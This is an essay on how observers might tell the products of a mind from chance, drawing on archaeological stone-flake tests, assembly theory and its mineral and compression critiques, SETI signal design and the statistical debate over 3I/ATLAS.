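A civilisation that uses no more energy than ours might still leave tools behind or send messages. An observer who finds a possible tool or message has to ask how often such a thing would arise without a mind. Archaeologists have asked this about stones for more than a century. They can check their answers better than anyone searching other planets, because they can watch rivers, machines, people and monkeys break stones today.

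### Stone tools and monkey flakes

A hard blow near the edge of a piece of flint sends a curved crack through the stone and splits off a thin, sharp flake. The flake usually has a bulge just below the point of impact, and the core it came from has a matching hollow. Frost and heat seldom leave these marks, but waves, rockfalls and glaciers sometimes do, because they also knock stones together.

Around 1900, some collectors believed that crudely chipped flints from very old deposits were the first human tools. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described similar flints from a cement works west of Paris, where a machine churned chalk with water and knocked the flints in the chalk together. Archaeologists could then compare the supposed tools with flints that nobody had tried to shape. In 1939 Alfred Barnes proposed a numerical test based on the angle between the surface that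 was struck and the scar left by the flake. People need an acute angle to control the break, while natural knocks often leave wider ones. Barnes accepted a collection as human work only if no more than a quarter of its angles were 90 degrees or wider. The test needs many stones because any single flake could be an accident.

Tests like this can show that a person or animal probably struck the stones, but not what they intended. According to *Tool skill impacts the archaeological evidence across technological primates*, researchers generally take flakes as evidence of deliberate behaviour, and often assume that making them requires planning and an understanding of the material. The oldest flakes may be 3.3 million years old, far older than our species.

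Studies of wild monkeys have weakened that assumption. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and others reported that capuchin monkeys in Brazil made sharp flakes by hitting stones together but did not use them. Yellow-breasted capuchins, another species, use stones to crack nuts. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that they unintentionally break off sharp-edged flakes like those archaeologists associate with early members of the human lineage. *Impacted Bones* notes that macaques also leave flakes that do not differ significantly from those of the Oldowan, a stone toolkit that appeared about 2.6 million years ago. Chimpanzees sometimes chip their stones when they miss a nut, but *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees* reports that they do not cut anything with the fragments.

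The flakes come from an optimiser, but the monkey is trying to open a nut. An archaeologist who ranked stones by sharpness would give the flakes a high score for a goal that no monkey had. We can therefore have good evidence of a mind in its product and still misjudge that mind's goal. *Free hand hitting of stone-like objects in wild gorillas* describes a related problem, that different processes can leave the same kind of stone.

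Archaeologists can reduce this uncertainty by looking for things that accidental flaking would not explain. Suppose 90 per cent of toolmakers' sites and 60 per cent of nut-cracking sites contain sharp flakes. Finding flakes then favours toolmakers by only 1.5 to 1. If 30 per cent of toolmakers' sites but only one in 200 nut-cracking sites contain bones with cut marks, finding such bones favours toolmakers by 60 to 1.

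DeMarines writes that other primates cannot reproduce Oldowan fracture patterns in experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the monkey flakes, though it may be true of cores from which someone struck many flakes in a planned order. Her case is stronger for the hand axe, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago. Its makers repeated the same symmetrical shape over many generations and in widely separated places, and nobody has seen a monkey produce one by accident.

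### Assembly theory

Archaeologists know how flint breaks, but a chemist studying a sample from another world may not know what its chemistry can produce. Assembly theory, which the chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and others developed, offers a measure that should depend less on such knowledge. This measure, the assembly index, is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, reusing anything already built.

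Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, gives two short strings as examples. The string 01010101 has an index of 3:

1. Join 0 and 1 to make 01.
2. Join two copies of 01 to make 0101.
3. Join two copies of 0101 to make 01010101.

The string 00011101 also has four zeros and four ones, but its index is 6. One of the shortest routes is to make 01, 00, 0001, 00011, 000111 and finally 00011101, using 01 twice.

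For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The theory also takes into account the number of identical copies. Chance might produce one very complicated molecule, but it is unlikely to produce the same one thousands of times. The theory combines the two quantities in a formula for the total "assembly" of a sample:

A = Σ e<sup>a</sup>(n − 1)/N,

where a is the index of each kind of object, n is the number of copies and N is the total number of objects. A molecule that occurs only once adds nothing, because n − 1 is then zero. Each extra joining step multiplies a molecule's contribution by e, or about 2.7.

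In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall, Mathis and colleagues tested whether a high assembly index is a sign of life. They used an instrument that weighs molecules, breaks them up and weighs the fragments. Molecules with a higher index should break into more kinds of fragment, and across more than 100 known molecules, the number of fragment signals correlated with the calculated index at 0.89. The researchers could therefore estimate an unknown molecule's index without working out its structure.

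They then analysed samples that included bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, coal, minerals and mixtures made by passing sparks through simple gases. They analysed some samples without knowing their origin, including one from a meteorite and one containing biological material about 14 million years old. Only samples from living things had molecules with an estimated index above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sediment sample from a bay fell below this threshold even though living things had made or altered them, so a low index does not rule out life.

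The threshold is an experimental result for a particular method. The instrument needs about 10,000 copies of a molecule to detect it, and *The Physics of Causation* (2026) says the threshold depends on the size of the sample and the sensitivity of the instrument. Testing a modest number of lifeless samples also cannot show that false positives are rare. If 20 lifeless samples produced no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A test with that error rate would be little use on worlds where life is rare.

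In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to simpler instruments like those planned for missions to Titan and Europa. They trained a program on measurements of known molecules to estimate the index without having to break molecules up in several stages. The program's accuracy depended on consistent instrument settings.

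### Minerals and compression

The most direct challenge to the threshold came from minerals. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) calculated the assembly index for clusters of atoms that form in water or molten rock and become part of crystals. The table compares some of these clusters with molecules found in living things, using the method of the 2021 paper. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) gives the same figures for the three biological molecules.

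| Molecule or cluster | Where it occurs | Assembly index |
|---|---|---|
| Asparagine | Proteins | 7 |
| Tryptophan | Proteins | 12 |
| Cluster in a tourmaline | Mineral | 14 |
| Cluster in paddlewheelite | Mineral | 17 |
| Cluster in ewingite | Mineral | 20 |
| ATP | Energy carrier in cells | 21 |
| Cluster in ilmajokite | Mineral | 21 |

A more exact method lowers the figures for ewingite and ilmajokite to 18. Ewingite forms in surroundings rich in oxygen, which on Earth comes from photosynthesis, but life plays no part in the formation of ilmajokite.

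Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, replied that the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules whose atoms share electrons in covalent bonds. They had measured the index of such molecules, while Hazen and colleagues had calculated the indices of mineral clusters from crystal structures. Walker and colleagues also doubted that anyone could count identical copies of these clusters, which readily change form in solution. They argued that other kinds of object should also have a threshold, but not necessarily the same one.

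In *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices’* (2024), Hazen and colleagues answered that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent, and that crystals up to a millimetre across suggest at least a billion copies in the original solution. They accepted that minerals might need a different threshold. They thought their results supported the general idea, since none of the mineral clusters reached 25 and some biological molecules far exceed it. But they also noted that if the theory covers only organic molecules, it cannot be the only test for life of any kind. This is a strong objection to a universal threshold, though the test could still be useful on Titan, which has plenty of organic chemistry.

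Other critics question whether the assembly index is new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the index is a version of the method behind ZIP files, which saves space by storing repeated passages once. In *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024) applied ordinary compression methods to data from the 2021 study and found that they separated living from non-living samples at least as well. One very simple method, which records how many times a symbol repeats in a row, correlated at 0.9 with the index across 18 samples.

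Bieniawski shows that the index is not the same as ZIP-style compression. A string of 64 zeros and a string of 012 repeated nine times both have an index of 6, but one ZIP-style method needs 18 steps for the zeros and 11 for the other string. The index equals the best possible result from another family of compression methods, which build a text from a set of rules. The critics were therefore right that the index is closely connected to compression, but wrong about which kind. For a mission, it matters more which measure gives fewer errors on new samples, and the 18 samples are too few to determine that.

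In *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) defend the index using the example of a chain molecule whose links spell out the first 100 digits of e, the number that appears in the formula for assembly. A short program can compute these digits, so the chain's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But a lifeless planet has no computer to run the program, so the chain is as hard to form by chance as a random chain of the same length. If the explorer found many copies of this molecule in the slurry, the high index would suggest life, and the match with e would suggest a mind that knew mathematics.

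Bacteria produce molecules well above the threshold, so a high index alone does not show that a mind was involved. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* adds that complicated medicines count as signs of technology, since people had to invent them. But a chemist who found an unfamiliar molecule with a high index could not tell from the index whether a cell or a laboratory had made it.

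### Noosignatures

DeMarines proposes searching specifically for minds. She defines a "noosignature", from the Greek word for mind, as a structured trace that a mind leaves in an object or signal, and that others can recognise as a mind's work even if they don't understand it. Nobody has deciphered the Indus script, for example, but it is still evidence of people who made meaningful marks. A noosignature need not come from advanced technology, so the term covers traces from the long period on Earth between the first stone tools and the first radio transmitters. On a planet whose inhabitants never built anything detectable from space, such traces might be the only evidence of them.

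She supports her claim that the field neglects this subject with the conference count described earlier, which also found only 14 abstracts on technosignatures, compared with an estimated 300 to 450 on biosignatures. A count from one conference shows what researchers focused on that year, but not whether more work on the subject would be useful.

DeMarines suggests using the assembly index to measure noosignatures, and predicts that it will rise through the archaeological record from the first flakes to writing. She acknowledges that nobody has systematically applied it to artefacts. Researchers have extended assembly theory to crystals and microprocessors, but applying it to stone tools is harder. The index counts steps that join parts together, whereas a toolmaker shapes flint by removing material. Hand axes are also similar rather than identical, so someone would have to decide how alike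 two must be to count as copies. Researchers could instead count the steps in making a tool. DeMarines cites a study of stone tools from the past 3.3 million years that found a marked rise in complexity within roughly the last 800,000 years. Such counts, however, rely on archaeologists' knowledge of how people work stone.

### Signals that stand out and signals that look like noise

In most searches for messages, astronomers look for radio signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies. Natural sources emit over wider bands because their particles move at different speeds, and each particle's motion shifts the frequency of its radiation. If the speeds of the atoms in a hydrogen cloud vary by 1 kilometre per second, its emission at 1,420 million hertz spreads over about 4,700 hertz. The narrowest known natural signals are hundreds of hertz wide, while a transmitter can easily stay within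 1 hertz. A narrow signal is also easier to detect, because a 1-hertz channel lets in a thousandth as much background noise as a 1,000-hertz channel.

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (2009) assumes that a receiver would also notice regular frequency shifts as the sender's planet rotated and orbited its star. The paper's test message repeats its content three times on average, so that a receiver who missed part of it could still recover the rest.

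This method relies on knowing what nature can produce, and that knowledge can be incomplete. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell and her colleagues detected radio pulses that arrived very regularly, every 1.3 seconds. They briefly considered an artificial origin before astronomers worked out that the source was a pulsar, a rapidly spinning remnant of a star.

A steady tone is easy to recognise but carries almost no information. An efficient sender would remove repetition and predictable patterns, which makes the message look random. Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and fog an eighth of the time each. An efficient code uses 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for fog. The average report takes 1.75 bits, the minimum for any code. If the reports are independent of one another, the stream of zeros and ones has exactly the statistics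 of fair coin tosses, so someone without the code could not tell that it contained a message.

In *The physical limits of communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended this result to light and radio waves. A sender with a fixed amount of energy can convey the most information by making every possible arrangement of photons with that energy equally likely. Physicists describe thermal radiation, the glow an object gives off because of its temperature, in the same way. The most efficient message therefore looks like the glow of a warm body to anyone who doesn't know the code. If the sender uses only the timing, energy or polarisation of the radiation and not its direction, the spectrum has a different shape, which astronomers could easily distinguish from ordinary thermal radiation.

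There are practical reasons to doubt that real messages would be so well hidden. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that real stars do not have perfect thermal spectra, because gases in their atmospheres absorb some of the light. A survey of 789,593 stars found only 17 that matched a perfect spectrum to within about 1 per cent, so a perfect match would be suspicious. An efficient sender would also avoid frequencies that gas and dust between the stars absorb. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) adds that the thermal spectrum is best only if the receiver catches all the transmitted power. At distances where most of the beam misses the receiver, a differently shaped spectrum is best.

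These objections concern the spectrum, but even an observer who noticed an odd spectrum could not read the message or show that there was one. The message might rank very highly by the sender's measure, bits sent per unit of energy. But without the code, it gives an observer no more evidence against chance than the heap of gravel did, so a better-optimised signal can be harder to recognise.

A sender who wants strangers to notice a message would avoid compressing it fully. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024) recommends against sending a one-way message in its most compressed form unless the receiver knows how to decompress it. Searches are therefore much better at finding deliberate beacons than at intercepting private messages. *Listening to the Standard Candles* (2026) reports a search for repeated timing codes in stars whose brightness rises and falls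 regularly. It found none, but all its tests looked for some form of repetition. A compressed message as strong as the repeated codes the search could detect would have looked like extra random variation in the timing. In one kind of star, it would have raised the usual variation by a factor of two to five, but the researchers did not check for such an increase. If they had found one, they would still have had to rule out natural causes in the star.

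### Wolfram's objection

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts that any abstract test could separate intelligence from other complex processes. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he bases this doubt on very simple programs. One of them, Rule 110, updates a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes white if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white, or if it and both its neighbours are black. Otherwise it becomes black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any calculation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

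Wolfram proposed that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computation. On this view, the computation in turbulent air may be as complex as that in a brain, and there is some truth in saying that the weather has a mind of its own. If so, a signal's complexity could never show that it came from a mind. We would recognise an alien intelligence only if its history and purposes were enough like ours.

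This is a good argument against treating complexity as a sign of intelligence, but it does not defeat the optimisation account. Two identical computers can perform the same range of calculations but achieve different things with them, since one may be running a random program while the other designs a bridge. Similarly, air may be capable of very complex computation, but if someone blocks a gust that would have knocked down a tree, the weather does not find another way to knock it down, whereas an animal whose path to food is blocked often finds another route.

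Wolfram could answer that we notice this difference only because we describe the world in terms of trees and food. The choice of description does matter, but a ranking that can be stated briefly can be evidence of steering even if it refers to nothing human. His objection is stronger for a finished object or a recorded signal, because an observer can no longer disturb its source.

### The argument over 3I/ATLAS

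In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third object known to have entered the solar system from interstellar space. They soon saw a cloud of gas and dust around it, like a comet's. That same month, Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb published a paper asking whether it might be alien technology. They described the paper as largely a teaching exercise.

They pointed to several oddities in the object's path. It lay within about five degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, although the object travelled in the opposite direction to the planets. If paths are random, about one in 500 should be this close to the plane and run in that direction. They also calculated that an object on this path, arriving at a random time, would have only about a one in 20,000 chance of passing so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Loeb later listed more oddities, including features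 of the object's gas and dust.

Multiplying these figures together exaggerates the evidence, even when the features are independent. The product of the first two is one in ten million, and each new oddity would make it smaller. Suppose an ordinary comet has ten independent features, and we calculate for each one the probability of a value at least that unusual. The ten probabilities will average about a half, yet their product will be smaller than one in 15,000 about half the time.

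Choosing the features after measuring them makes the problem much worse. If astronomers measure 200 independent features of an ordinary comet, the oddest will typically have a probability of about one in 200, the next about two in 200, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the five oddest gives about one in 2.7 billion. But there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five features from 200, so finding five this odd is not surprising.

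The published figures involve choices of this kind. An orbit equally close to the plane but in the same direction as the planets would probably have attracted attention too, and counting it doubles the probability to one in 250. The object passed Venus at about 97 million kilometres, nearly as far as Venus is from the Sun, and someone who had decided beforehand what counted as a close approach might not have included it. Some of the oddities may also share a cause. For instance, a glow pointing towards the Sun and an unusual polarisation of the light both depend on the dust.

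Astronomers also had only two earlier interstellar objects for comparison, so they had little idea of what was normal. As Sober's objection to the design argument implies, the figures mean little unless someone can estimate how likely an alien spacecraft would be to have the same features. Nobody knows whether such a craft would pass near Venus or give off gas like a comet.

Oddities can still justify a closer look, as long as the next test uses new evidence. The July 2025 paper suggested such a test by proposing that a spacecraft might brake behind the Sun in late October to stay in the solar system. The object did not brake, and it continued outwards on a path that fits a comet.
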